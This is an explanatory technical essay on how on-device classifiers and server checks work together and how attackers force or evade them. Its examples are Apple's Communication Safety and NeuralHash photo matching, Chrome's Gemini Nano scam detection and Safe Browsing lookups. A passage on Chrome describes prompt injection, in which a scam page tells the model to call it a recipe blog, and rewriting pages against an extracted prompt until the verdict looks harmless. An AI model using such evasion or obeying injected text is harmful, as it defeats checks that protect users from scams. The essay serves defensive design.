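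Apple dropped the notification before launch. TidBITS's *Communication Safety Requires a Screen Time Password in Latest Systems* (2024) reports that children of all ages could dismiss the warnings in the version that shipped in December 2021. According to AppleInsider's *Apple relying on Communication Safety to stem tide of CSAM blackmail*, Apple was concerned that notifying parents too soon could expose a child to violence or abuse. Critics had raised a similar concern.

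Since iOS 18, a local verdict that flags a picture has blocked a child under 13 from viewing it until a parent enters a passcode, provided the parent has set one. TidBITS gives the example of a false alarm on a picture of children in swimsuits at a pool. The child can skip the picture or ask an adult about it, so a parent normally hears of the alarm from the child, before anyone has opened the picture. From iOS 27, the parent can also uncover parts of the picture with a slider. A deliberately triggered false alarm can still keep a harmless picture from a child whose parent is away or unwilling to help, but it no longer sends an accusation.

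Apple's 2021 argument also doesn't cover explicit pictures that the classifier misses. If an outside sender alters an explicit picture until the classifier passes it, the child sees the picture with no blur and no warning. Keeping data on the device doesn't prevent this attack, which is probably the more important one for a feature that protects children from other people's pictures. The review also stated that adults faced no adversarial attacks because the classifier was off for their accounts. That is out of date, since adults can now turn on a similar feature called Sensitive Content Warning.

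From iOS 27, Communication Safety also lets a child who receives a flagged nude picture in iMessage report the sender. Apple reviews the picture before it acts against the sender's account or contacts the authorities. The local verdict only triggers the option to report. Because the child must then file the report and Apple's reviewers must agree before Apple acts, forcing a false alarm is a poor way to get someone into trouble.

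### How Chrome uses Gemini Nano

Google introduced a different arrangement in May 2025 with version 137 of Chrome, aimed at tech-support scams. These are pages that imitate a serious computer fault and persuade the visitor to pay for a repair or to let the scammer control the machine. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, describe the process:

1. A page does something typical of these scams, such as using the keyboard lock, a browser function that lets a page capture key presses.
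2. Chrome passes the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a small language model on the device, and asks it for security signals such as the page's intent.
3. Chrome sends the signals to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites.
4. Safe Browsing combines them with other information about the site and reaches the final verdict.
5. If the verdict is that the page is probably a scam, Chrome covers it with a warning.

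The local model can therefore only supply evidence for a server check. Even the server's verdict leads to a warning that users can click through, as Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* confirms.

Google runs part of the check on the device because the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, often too briefly for Google's crawlers to find it. Some sites also show crawlers a harmless page and everyone else the scam, but a model in the browser examines the page the user sees.

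Chrome sends the signals only for people who opted in to Enhanced Protection, a setting that shares more data with Google. Everyone else benefits later, when Google adds the newly found sites to its blocklists.

Attackers can study the part of this system that runs on the device. Petrovic (2025), in *What does Gemini think about your brand?*, found the model's weights in a 3 GB file in a test version of Chrome, along with the prompt for scam detection. As he reconstructed it, the prompt asks for the brand the page represents and a one-sentence summary of the page's intent. The details may have changed since January 2025, but a scammer with a copy of the weights and prompt could rewrite a page until the summary sounded harmless. The scammer couldn't test the page against Safe Browsing's other information in the same way.

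Bawa and colleagues say Google is working with research partners on two possible exploits, prompt injection and timing bypass. In prompt injection, a page contains text that the language model treats as an instruction. A scam page could, for example, include an instruction to describe it as a recipe blog. Google doesn't explain timing bypass, but because the check runs in the background to avoid interrupting browsing, a page could presumably show its scam before the verdict arrives or show only harmless content until the check is over.

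A device owner could also forge the signals, as the researchers did with the age check described earlier. He would gain nothing by hiding scams from himself, but forged signals about a competitor's honest site could put it on a blocklist if Google trusted them too readily. The server therefore needs other evidence to support the signals before relying on them.

Google extended this arrangement in 2026. According to Google's *Chrome 145 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026), Chrome on Android has since January requested a final verdict from Safe Browsing whenever it detects a scam locally from a page's visual features, again only under Enhanced Protection. By August, Chromium's code also contained a switch to replace the on-device model with a server model for scam detection on Android, with a daily limit on scans.

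Chrome Story's *Chromium Tests Flag to Warn Users on Suspicious Sites* (2026) reports another experiment, in which developers added a warning in May for sites that Google's servers flag as suspicious but have not confirmed as malicious. The warning is off by default. It would match an uncertain verdict with a mild response, but acting on uncertain verdicts would also produce more false warnings.

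Google has also changed its wording. Chrome's settings used to describe the on-device models as running "without sending your data to Google servers". In May 2026, That Privacy Guy's *Google quietly removes on device AI privacy claim* published screenshots of the same description without those words. The blog's author, a privacy campaigner, suspects a legal or technical reason, but Google has not confirmed one. The old wording fitted badly with scam detection, which can keep the page text on the device but send a summary of it to Google.

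### Thirty matches before anyone looks

Apple's cancelled photo-matching system could have led to the most serious consequence, a report that might start a police investigation, so Apple gave a single local match no effect on its own. Its servers could not have read anything about any match until an account had about 30 of them. Apple's reviewers would then have examined low-resolution versions of the matching pictures before disabling the account and reporting the user.

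The threshold works because false matches by chance are rare and seldom pile up in one account. Suppose one innocent picture in a million matches the list and a user has a million pictures. The expected number of false matches, m, is then 1. If the matches are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k of them:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

For m = 1 and k = 30, this is 0.368 divided by 2.65 × 10³², or about 1.4 × 10⁻³³. Including the chances of 31 or more matches hardly changes the result. The table shows how quickly the probability falls as the threshold rises.

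| Matches required | Chance that this innocent account reaches them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 1 in 9 million |
| 15 | 1 in 3 trillion |
| 30 | about 10⁻³³ |

Fifteen matches would have been enough here to meet Apple's target of a less than one in a trillion chance of wrongly flagging an account. Apple chose 30 because it assumed every library was larger than the largest real one. A threshold of 30 meets the target for libraries of up to about 5.7 million pictures if one picture in a million is a false match.

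The assumed rate was also cautious, at 33 times the measured rate of three in 100 million, although Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude. A separate test found no false matches among about 500,000 pornographic pictures. That test was too small to confirm the assumed rate for such material, because a true rate of six per million would still produce no false matches about one time in 20.

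The calculation depends heavily on false matches being independent. People often take several nearly identical photographs in a row, which are likely to match or not match together. Suppose the million pictures consist of 100,000 sets of ten, and a false match on one picture means a match on the whole set. The expected number of false matches is still 1, but three falsely matched sets are now enough to reach 30. The chance of that is about 1 in 6,500, unless the system counts near-identical pictures only once.

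Some kinds of picture may also match more often than others. The previous section's estimate for faces was one false match in 1,700, assuming the list held a million similar face pictures. At that rate, a library of 50,000 face pictures would have about 29 false matches on average and nearly an even chance of reaching 30. The list's real contents are unknown, so this only illustrates how much the threshold depends on the assumed rate.

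None of these figures applies to someone who sends 30 prepared pictures. With the extracted model, he can test each forced collision before sending it and discard any that fail. Thirty matches then take about 30 times as much work as one, while for chance matches each additional match multiplies the improbability. To get an innocent person reported, the attacker would also need:

- hashes that are on the real, encrypted list;
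- a way to get the pictures into the victim's iCloud Photos library;
- pictures that also match under a second, independent hash on Apple's servers;
- low-resolution versions that a human reviewer would mistake for abuse material.

The last two points conflict with the second. A victim is more likely to save pictures that look innocent, but a reviewer would reject them for the same reason. Apple planned these safeguards before NeuralHash leaked. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) dates Apple's review to 13 August, five days before the news of the extraction. In that review, Apple explained that the second hash was there to reject adversarial pictures.

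A threshold also lets some content go undetected. Someone with 20 listed pictures would never come to Apple's attention, and someone with 100 would only have to alter about 71 of them to stay below 30. Apple accepted this, since it described the aim as finding collections.

### What the local model misses never reaches the server

Chrome and Apple's photo system both use the local model as a prefilter, so the server examines only what the device has flagged. To detect phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, Chrome sends visual features to Google's servers "for pages deemed suspicious" (Google, 2022).

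The system catches an item only if both the local model and the server model flag it. If an attacker alters pages so that the local model flags only 5% of them, a server model that recognises 99% of what it receives will catch 4.95%, and a perfect one would catch 5%. A server check after a prefilter can remove false alarms, but it can't recover anything the prefilter missed.

A second route to the server helps if it does not depend on the local model's score. A source file that Chromium's developers still maintain for detecting dangerous pages (Chromium, 2020) includes several such routes. Chrome can start a check because a page requests full-screen mode or contains a credit-card form, because a server lookup flagged the page's address as suspicious, or because the user reported the page. A scammer can read the list of triggers and design a page that avoids some of them, but has less control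 over what Google already knows about an address or whether a visitor reports the page.

Another remedy is to send the server a random sample of the items that the local model did not flag. If each view of a page is sampled with probability r, the page escapes sampling after n views with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a page seen 1,000 times escapes with probability 0.37, and one seen 10,000 times with probability 0.00005. Sampling remains useful after the weights leak because each visitor's browser makes a fresh random choice, so even an attacker who knows the rate from the code can't predict which views will be sampled.

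Sampling works best against content that many people see. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 views, a scam page that lasts ten minutes needs about 100 visitors a minute for a 63% chance of being sampled, and some of them will have fallen for the scam by then. The attacker can also spread 10,000 views over 1,000 addresses. Each address then has only a 1% chance of being sampled, but the server will almost certainly receive at least one page from the campaign. The server's operators can use that page to learn how the evasion works and to find similar pages.

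The effective sampling rate also depends on consent. If only one visitor in ten has agreed to share data, a nominal rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 10,000, and a page seen 10,000 times again has a 0.37 probability of never being sampled. Sampling a page helps only if the server then recognises it as dangerous.

When it introduced Enhanced Protection, Google (2020) announced that Chrome would send "a small sample of pages" to help discover new threats. Chromium's code shows that Chrome doesn't run its phishing classifier on pages that match an allowlist of trusted sites, but can send a random sample of those matches to Google. A comment in the code gives the rate as 1 in 100,000, much lower than the 1 in 100 for other Safe Browsing measures, because allowlist matches are so common. However, the value set in the code is 0.000001, or one in a million. At that rate, a page seen 10,000 times has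 a 99% chance of never being sampled. The sample also tests only the allowlist, because it excludes pages that the local model scored as safe.

Private messages are much less suitable for sampling. A picture sent to one person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering the sample, so a sender who targets individuals is unlikely to be caught. At that rate, a service that carries a billion pictures a day would still send a million private pictures to its servers daily, nearly all of them innocent.

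### When the device cannot ask a server

Some decisions have to rely on the local verdict because a server can't respond in time or can't be reached at all. Communication Safety, for example, covers AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby devices and can work without an internet connection. Google's on-device scam detection for phone calls has to warn the user during the conversation, because a warning after the victim has transferred money comes too late to prevent the loss.

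A user's settings can also prevent a server check. Chrome runs no phishing classifier in Incognito, its private browsing mode, and it sends Gemini Nano's signals to Google for users only if they have chosen Enhanced Protection. TechRadar's *You can now turn off the Google Chrome AI model* describes a setting in a test version of Chrome that turns off the local model as well. A server must not treat the absence of signals from a device as evidence that a page is safe.

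An attacker who runs a public Wi-Fi network could also block requests to the server, so the designer has to decide in advance what happens when no answer arrives. When Chrome cannot reach the privacy server it uses to check web addresses, it may check the address against a list on the device. This catches dangerous sites that Google had found by the list's last update, but not ones it has found since.

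If the content can wait, the device can postpone the decision. A messaging app could keep a flagged picture blurred while the phone is offline, let the recipient open it anyway, and request a server check once the connection returns. The device can't postpone the decision during a phone call, so the local verdict should at most warn the user. Otherwise, an attacker could force a false alarm that cuts off a genuine call from the user's bank.

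## Confirming local verdicts with a secret check on the server

When the device can reach a server and the decision can wait, a second model on the server can examine what the local model has flagged. This helps most if the company never ships the second model to users, because attackers then have no copy to test a picture on before sending it. A model kept on the server this way is called a secret check. Apple's cancelled photo-matching system is the best-documented design that includes one.

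### From thirty matches to a report

In its security review of August 2021, Apple described what would happen to photos on their way to iCloud:

1. The phone attaches an encrypted record to each photo. The record holds the result of the NeuralHash comparison and a reduced copy of the picture, such as a low-resolution version.
2. Once an account passes the threshold of about 30 matches, Apple's servers can decrypt the records of the matching pictures and see the reduced copies.
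3. The servers apply a second, independent perceptual hash to the reduced copies and compare the results with the database of known abuse material.
4. If the second hash confirms the finding, Apple's reviewers look at the reduced copies. If they see abuse material, they disable the account and report the user to a child-safety organisation.

The reviewers only have to decide whether the pictures show abuse. They can't check whether a picture is the same as a listed one, because Apple doesn't have the listed pictures. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is the only non-governmental organisation that may legally hold them.

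This also affects the second hash. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a security blog post, points out that the child-safety organisations would have had to help prepare the second database, either by sending Apple reduced copies of the listed pictures or by computing the second hashes themselves. To compute them, each organisation would need the secret hash, which could then leak from any of them.

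Apple never put its system into public use, so everything known about its performance comes from analysis. Apple's review gives test results for NeuralHash but none for the second hash, whose details Apple kept private. Nobody outside the company has measured how many forced collisions the second hash would have caught.

### When Apple disclosed the second hash

Critics disagreed with Apple over whether it had planned the second hash from the start. The earliest dated evidence is *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (Forsyth, 2021), a two-page assessment dated 13 July by a computer-vision professor to whom Apple had described the system in detail. It covers the threshold, the reduced copies and Apple's review, but does not mention a second hash. Apple announced the system in early August and described the second hash in its security review, released on 13 August.

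News of the extraction and the first collision came on 18 August. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a blog post that collects reactions, quotes the reporter Russell Brandom on Apple's call with journalists about the findings. Apple said it had built the system with collisions in mind, and stressed that the second hash would identify a colliding picture as an error before a person saw it. The post also quotes Schneier, who was not convinced that the second hash was part of the original design, because the original specification did not discuss it.

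Apple had therefore described the second hash before anyone published a collision, but the dates don't show when Apple designed it. Forsyth's overview doesn't mention the second hash, which is only weak evidence that Apple added it late, since such a short overview could easily leave out a safeguard.

On the day of the first collision, Schneier also wrote that Apple never seemed to have considered the adversarial context of the system as a whole. That is too harsh about forced collisions, which Apple's review gives as the reason for the second hash. The criticism is fairer about evasion, because the review describes no defence against it.

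Apple also responded to the collisions by saying that the extracted model was a generic version and not the final one, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. And Apple would have had to ship that version to every phone, where attackers could have extracted it the same way.

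### What two checks in series do to errors

Two checks are in series if the second examines only what the first has flagged, and the system acts only if both flag an item. Let a be the probability that the local model flags an item, and b the probability that the secret check also flags it, given that the local model did. The probability that both flag it is then:

P(both) = a × b

The formula applies to innocent pictures, for which a low result is good, and to listed ones, for which it is bad.

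In the experiment on the extracted NeuralHash, 90.81% of forced collisions succeeded, so a = 0.9081 for an attacker with the weights. No measured value of b exists for Apple's second hash. The values in this table are illustrative:

| Forced collisions that also fool the secret check | Attempts that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 35% | 32% |
| 100% | 91% |

The attacker can discard failures before sending anything, so all the pictures he sends will pass the local check, and the share that passes both checks is b. Making NeuralHash somewhat harder to attack would increase the computing time he needs but hardly change this share.

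Apple's review does not specify how many of the 30 matches the second hash must confirm. Suppose 1% of an attacker's collisions fool the secret check. If one confirmed picture is enough, an attacker who sends 30 collisions has a 26% chance of getting at least one through. If the servers again require 30 confirmed matches, he has to send about 3,000 pictures on average. If 35% of the collisions fool the check (b = 35%), at least one confirmation out of 30 is almost certain, but 30 confirmations still take about 86 pictures on average. These figures assume that the pictures' results are independent. A designer who uses a threshold should apply it again after the secret check.

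Two checks in series also catch fewer genuine copies than one. If the local model recognises 90% of copies and the secret check confirms 90% of those, the system catches 81%. The designer can recover most of the loss by making the secret check less strict, since it receives few innocent pictures anyway. In Apple's test, NeuralHash wrongly matched three in 100 million pictures. If the secret check wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 of those false matches, the rate would fall to three in 100 billion. If it also confirmed 99% of the genuine copies it received, the system would catch 89% of all copies. But a less strict check is easier to fool.

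A server has an advantage in recognising copies because the company chooses its hardware. Rounding errors can make NeuralHash give slightly different results on different devices. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* quotes the developer Hector Martin, who put the difference between an iPad and a Mac at nine bits. Apple's system needed exact matches, so Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* concludes that Apple would have had to make the results consistent or put every variant on the list.

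Evasion sets a to zero, which makes a × b zero however good the secret check is. Educated Guesswork offers only one main countermeasure, keeping NeuralHash secret, which would have undermined Apple's promise that researchers could inspect it. The blog adds that the design assumes nobody seriously tries to evade it, since anyone can do so by turning off iCloud Photos.

Forsyth had expected the lack of feedback to protect the system, because users who never learned which pictures matched could not find abuse pictures that were safe to upload. Extracting the model weakened this protection. Someone who has a listed picture can alter it, run the model and see whether the hash has changed.

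A designer who is more worried about missed content than about false alarms can let either check raise the alarm. For two independent checks that each catch 90% of copies and wrongly flag one innocent picture in 10,000, the results would be:

| Rule | Copies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both must flag | 81% | 1 in 100 million |
| Either may flag | 99% | 1 in 5,000 |

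If either check can flag a picture on its own, an attacker has to evade both. But the server must then check every picture, which defeats the privacy purpose of the local model unless the server can do so without learning what the pictures show.

### How independent the second check is

How much a secret check reduces false alarms depends on b, the share of wrong local matches that it confirms. The second hash has to give different codes to pictures that share a code under the first. Educated Guesswork explains that it isn't enough for the second hash's codes to differ from the first's. For example, passing NeuralHash's 96 bits through a cryptographic hash would produce codes that look new, but two pictures with the same NeuralHash would still share a code, so b would be 100%.

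The blog's author guessed that Apple's second hash had a structure like NeuralHash's but used different features. He suggested that Apple publish statistics on how much the two hashes overlap, which it could do without revealing the secret one.

Accidental false matches can coincide even if the hashes work differently. Take two hashes that make mistakes only on close-up faces, which make up a tenth of all pictures. Each wrongly matches one face in 1,000, or one picture in 10,000 overall. Both will be wrong about one picture in 10 million, which is ten times the rate predicted by multiplying their overall rates, because they make all their mistakes on the same tenth of the pictures.

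Real hashes may share this weakness, since Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that both NeuralHash and PhotoDNA produced false matches on faces. A designer should therefore measure b separately for faces and other common subjects rather than rely on an average over all pictures.

Deliberate collisions are a different problem because the attacker chooses how to make them. In the earlier three-bit example, the listed picture at (0.60, 0.25) and the altered innocent picture at (0.40, 0.70) had the same hash. A secret bit that is 1 when z₁ − z₂ is positive and 0 otherwise would expose this collision, because the difference is 0.35 for the listed picture and −0.30 for the altered one.

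An attacker who expects a secret bit can try to match the listed picture's position instead of just its hash. If he moves the innocent picture to (0.58, 0.27), all three public bits still match, and the secret bit matches too because z₁ − z₂ is 0.31. He doesn't need to know the secret line, since a line is unlikely to pass between two points this close together. This works if both hashes start from the same features. If the secret hash uses its own features, two pictures that are close together in NeuralHash's features may be far apart in the secret hash's features.

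Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) used a similar idea in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*. They attacked points inside the calculation instead of its final output, and produced collisions that transferred to hashes of other lengths or to other model architectures. An attacker using this method did not need to know the details of a particular algorithm.

Roboflow found early evidence in the defender's favour on 18 August 2021, when it used CLIP to distinguish two pictures that had the same NeuralHash. The pictures, a photograph of a dog and an artificial image, were the first published NeuralHash collision. CLIP, an OpenAI model, converts pictures and words into lists of numbers, so that a program can calculate how close a picture is to a word. Roboflow compared both pictures with the 10,000 most common English words. "Dog" was the second-closest word to the photograph,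 after "lycos", and the closest words to the artificial image included "generated" and "computed".

The test covered one pair of pictures. Whoever made the artificial one had adjusted it only against NeuralHash, so the result shows that this collision did not transfer to CLIP by accident. CLIP is public, so an attacker who suspected that a company used it could calculate gradients for both models and alter a picture until it fooled both. Roboflow plausibly argued that this would be much harder than fooling one model, but did not try it. 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against* presented the test as one way Apple's second check might work, though Apple has not confirmed this.

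Deliberate attacks on image search can transfer from one model to another. *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing* (2021) describes a method for altering a picture so that a search system returns pictures from a category the attacker has chosen. Pictures built against a hash based on one neural network, VGG11, scored 82.25% against a hash based on another, ResNet18, compared with 72.26% for an earlier attack. The score measures how highly pictures from the chosen category rank in the results, not how often the attack succeeds. The experiment did not involve NeuralHash, and getting into a broad category is easier than matching one listed picture.

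These results, along with the earlier finding in *Bugs in our Pockets* that attacks transfer readily between perceptual hashes, are a reason to doubt unmeasured values of b as low as 1%. They don't show what b would be for a well-chosen secret hash.

### What a designer can vary

A designer can make the secret check differ from the local model in four main ways:

- **Architecture.** This is an easy change, but collisions can transfer between architectures, so it gives limited protection by itself.
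- **Training data.** Two networks trained on the same pictures probably learn many of the same features. Separate data should reduce the overlap, as long as the secret check isn't just a lightly adjusted version of a public model.
- **Input resolution.** Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels. If the server replaces each block of 16 pixels with their average, independent random changes shrink to about a quarter of their size. Broad patches of colour survive, however, and these are common in forced NeuralHash collisions.
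- **Type of feature.** Pairing NeuralHash, whose features Zhang and colleagues classify as pixel-scale, with a secret hash that measures larger patterns forces the attacker to control both kinds of feature at once.

The last of these probably gives the most independence but doesn't guarantee it, because AtkScopes works against hashes at every scale. Zhang and colleagues set up the attack to target one hash at a time, which is easier than making a single picture that fools several.

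In Apple's design, the phone makes the reduced copy, so an attacker can study that step and check that his changes survive it. But he has no copy of the second hash, and the server doesn't reveal its result. The most he can do is get at least 30 prepared pictures into an account and see whether Apple disables it. This makes methods that estimate gradients from thousands of outputs impractical.

The attacker's best option is probably to attack NeuralHash and several public hashes at the same time, hoping that a picture that fools all of them will also fool the secret one. The designer should measure b on pictures made this way. A test that uses collisions aimed only at the local model, like Roboflow's, is likely to overstate how well the secret check works.

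A secret check could also use a classifier that judges what a picture shows. Most classifiers would still label a picture of a kitten correctly after someone altered it to match a listed hash. Such a classifier is difficult to train for abuse material because few organisations may legally hold the pictures. A company that checks for scams or graphic violence doesn't face that restriction.

### The dispute over secrecy

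Secrecy makes the second check hard for outsiders to trust. Apple defended its system partly by pointing out that security researchers could inspect the software on the phone, including NeuralHash and the threshold, but they could not inspect the second hash. If it had a bias, or if Apple changed it under pressure from a government, nobody outside Apple would know.

The reply is that the secret check can only veto, because it runs only on pictures the phone has already matched. If it wrongly rejects a match, an offender may escape, but if it wrongly confirms one, the case goes to human reviewers, as it would have without the check. On this view, the secret check can't leave an innocent person worse off than having no check at all.

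Educated Guesswork describes a way around this reply. Apple could put pictures that different governments object to on one worldwide list, so that every phone would pass the same inspection. Its servers could then use the second hash to compare matches with a separate list for each country. The servers could still only veto matches, but by choosing which ones to veto, Apple could apply a different policy in each country without changing the phones.

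Apple's other safeguards limit this. A picture gets onto the phone's list only if child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions have submitted it, and Apple promised to let outside auditors confirm this. Educated Guesswork objects that two governments could agree to submit each other's pictures. Even then, the plan would work only if reviewers reported pictures that do not show abuse, and Apple promised to refuse any request to tell them to. The claim that the secret check can only veto is therefore accurate, but it reassures users only as far as they trust the phone's list and the reviewers.

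A company could make a secret check partly accountable by publishing the overlap statistics that Educated Guesswork asked for and letting an auditor test the model under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret model's file, as Apple planned to do for its encrypted list. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the model, but an auditor could later use it to verify which version the company had been using.

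Relying on secrecy is more reasonable for a server than for a phone. Educated Guesswork notes that companies such as Facebook run perceptual hashes on their own servers, where they can hide the algorithm from attackers.

### Reviewers and floods of false matches

Human reviewers are the last protection against a false report, and an attacker can try to overwhelm them. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher quoted by 9to5Mac, argued that NeuralHash didn't need to be secret because a forced collision could only "annoy Apple's response team with some garbage images" until Apple added a filter. The second hash is such a filter.

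Its value to reviewers depends on b. Suppose attackers get 30 forced collisions into each of 10,000 accounts, reviewers take five seconds per picture, and the queue also contains 30,000 genuine abuse pictures. If the servers pass on every picture that the secret check confirms, the workload is:

| Forced collisions that the secret check confirms | Harmless pictures to review | Time spent on them | Harmless share of the queue |
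|---|---|---|---|
| All (no secret check) | 300,000 | 417 hours | 91% |
| 35% | 105,000 | 146 hours | 78% |
| 1% | 3,000 | 4 hours | 9% |

The share of reviewed pictures that are harmless may matter more than the hours spent reviewing them. Reviewers who reject nine pictures out of ten could begin to reject real abuse material by habit, and a short-staffed company might start to suspend accounts before anyone has looked at the pictures. Educated Guesswork expects human review to prevent most false reports to the police, but to work less well if the volume is huge. Low-resolution copies make review harder, particularly if the attacker uses legal pornography, because a tired reviewer is more likely to mistake pornography than a picture of a kitten for abuse material.

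Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who posts an altered picture anonymously and lets other people forward it, so that each of them triggers a false alarm. Apple's threshold would have protected accounts with only a single match, but a messaging service that acts on individual matches lacks this protection.

An attacker can also alter the illegal picture instead of the innocent one. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that someone could manipulate an item before it enters the database so that its hash matches the hash of a chosen harmless item. If the harmless item is a popular photograph, everyone who has saved it gets a false match, without the attacker sending them anything. A secret check would reject these matches unless the two pictures also collide under the secret hash. The report recommends human verification as a further safeguard against collisions.

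### If the secret model leaks too

PhotoDNA, which has leaked several times, shows how much protection a secret hash can lose. More than 150 organisations use it, according to a European Commission report quoted by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. Deryck and colleagues described PhotoDNA mathematically and used that description to build attacks that succeed in close to 100% of cases and take seconds or minutes on a laptop. Their attacks can also produce exact collisions, while earlier ones produced only near-collisions.

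If a hash stays on one company's servers, fewer people hold it and it may remain secret for longer. If it does leak, an attacker can alter a picture against both models at once and check the result before sending it, and b could approach 100%. Reviewers would then receive nearly all the forced collisions, but they would still report only pictures that looked like abuse material. The leak would not help with evasion, because evasion already bypasses the secret check.

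Educated Guesswork points out that Apple could replace a compromised second hash without updating anyone's phone. The child-safety organisations would have to recompute the hash of every listed picture from the original, because an old hash can't be converted into a new one. *Media Integrity and Authentication* lists this as a general weakness of hash databases, since an organisation that changes its hash may be unable to migrate its database. A designer should therefore confirm that someone keeps the original pictures and can legally process them again.

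The company also has to notice if the secret model leaks. Harmless pictures that pass both checks should be rare, so a sudden increase suggests that someone has obtained the secret model or found an attack that transfers to it. Apple planned for reviewers to refer such cases to its engineers instead of just closing them. The engineers could then measure how often new forced collisions pass the second hash, and replace that hash if the rate had risen.

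## Running the server check without exposing users' data

A company puts a model on the phone so that private content can stay there, but a server check sends some of that content to the company. Suppose a messaging service carries a billion pictures a day and its on-device nudity classifier wrongly flags one innocent picture in 10,000. If every phone uploads its flagged pictures for the server to check, the service receives 100,000 innocent private pictures a day. Many are probably sensitive, since such classifiers tend to wrongly flag pictures that show a lot of skin.

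A privacy-preserving server check is designed to keep the server from learning much about unflagged content. The phone can send encrypted records that the server can decrypt only if they match a list, or it can send part of a hash through a relay that hides the sender. It can also send encrypted data that the server processes without decrypting it, or send the content itself to a server whose software the phone has verified.

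### Encrypted vouchers in Apple's photo-matching system

In Apple's cancelled system, the phone had to compare each photo with a list it could not read, and Apple was to learn nothing about photos that did not match. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, describe the solution, a form of private set intersection. This technique finds the items that two parties' lists have in common without revealing the other items. It works as follows:

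1. Apple chooses a secret number, α, and uses it to disguise every hash on the list. It puts the results in a table, fills the empty slots with random values that look the same, and ships the table to all phones in a system update.
2. For each photo on its way to iCloud, the phone computes the NeuralHash, which determines the two slots where a match could be. It combines the hash and the contents of those slots with fresh random numbers to make encryption keys.
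3. The phone encrypts a reduced copy of the photo in two layers and sends the result, called a voucher, to Apple.
4. Apple uses α to try to open the outer layer, which works only if the photo's hash is on the list.
5. The inner layer needs another key, which Apple can assemble only from enough matching vouchers.

Ordinary numbers can illustrate the outer layer. Let α be 5. Apple publishes L = 5, which is α times a public base value of 1. A listed hash with the value 3 appears in the table as P = 5 × 3 = 15. A phone with a matching photo picks two random numbers, say 2 and 4, and computes:

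Q = 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10

S = 2 × 15 + 4 × 5 = 50

The phone locks the outer layer with a key made from S and sends Q with it. Apple multiplies Q by 5, gets 50 and can open the layer. If the photo's hash were 8 and led to the same slot, S would still be 50, but Q would be 20. Apple would get 100, which produces the wrong key. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find α by dividing L by the base value. The real system uses points on an elliptic curve, and nobody knows a practical way to do that division with them. The phone therefore can't tell whether its photo matched.

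The key to the inner layer depends on secret sharing. Suppose the threshold is three matches and the key is the number 7. The phone chooses a polynomial that starts with 7 and has random coefficients after that, such as 7 + 2x + x². It puts one value of the polynomial in each matching voucher. The values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 15 and 22. Three points determine a quadratic curve, so Apple can calculate its value at x = 0:

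3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7

Two shares reveal nothing about the key. For example, the curve 9 − x + 2x² also passes through 10 and 15 but gives a key of 9, and every other possible key has a curve through the same two points. The real system uses arithmetic in a finite field, where all these keys are equally likely. A threshold of 30 requires a polynomial of degree 29.

Apple could still count the outer layers it had opened and learn that an account had, say, four matches. The phone therefore replaces some vouchers with synthetic ones. Their outer layer always opens, but they hold a dummy share and no picture. Apple can't distinguish them from real matches until the account passes the threshold. After that, a further calculation separates the real shares from the dummies, and Apple can read the reduced copies of the matching photos, which are then checked with the second hash and by the reviewers.

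In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, a review that Apple published, the cryptographer Pinkas confirms that the system reveals nothing about non-matching photos. The system adds little computation or delay, because the work for each photo doesn't grow with the length of the list and the phone never has to wait for a reply. A small share of listed hashes don't fit in the table, so the system misses those pictures until an update rebuilds the table. It also recognises only exact matches.

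Users still have to trust the list. Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest server could put extra hashes in the slots that should hold random values. A trusted third party shown the secret list could certify that the table on the phones matches it, but Apple chose to rely on safeguards outside the protocol.

### Partial hashes sent through a relay

Chrome has to warn the user about a dangerous site before the page does harm, so it needs an answer from the server within moments. Until 2024, its standard protection checked addresses against a list on the device, which it updated every 30 to 60 minutes. According to Google (2024), most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes. Even if Google discovered a ten-minute site immediately, an update every 30 minutes would have only a one in three chance of arriving while the site was up, and an hourly update would have a one in six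 chance. The list was also becoming too large for some devices.

A list on Google's server can include a site as soon as Google discovers it, but sending every address to Google would reveal people's browsing history. Google therefore introduced a lookup that sends only part of a hash, the last steps of which Kowatek's *Google’s Safe Browsing protection in Chrome goes real-time* lists in detail:

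1. Chrome checks whether the address is on its stored list of safe sites. If so, it sends nothing.
2. Otherwise, it computes a cryptographic hash of the address and keeps only the first four bytes, the prefix.
3. It encrypts the prefix so that only Google can read it, and sends it to a relay run by another company, Fastly.
4. The relay removes the user's IP address and forwards the encrypted prefix.
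5. Google returns the full hashes of all unsafe addresses that begin with that prefix.
6. Chrome compares these with the full hash of the address and shows a warning if one matches.

Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion prefixes. If the list held a million unsafe addresses, a safe address would share a prefix with one of them about once in 4,300 lookups. The device makes the final comparison, so a shared prefix doesn't cause a false warning.

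The prefix alone gives limited privacy because Google could compute the prefixes of well-known pages in advance and guess from a prefix that somebody had visited one of them. The relay hides who that was by keeping the IP address from Google. Fastly sees the address but can't read the prefix, so users have to trust the two companies not to combine their records.

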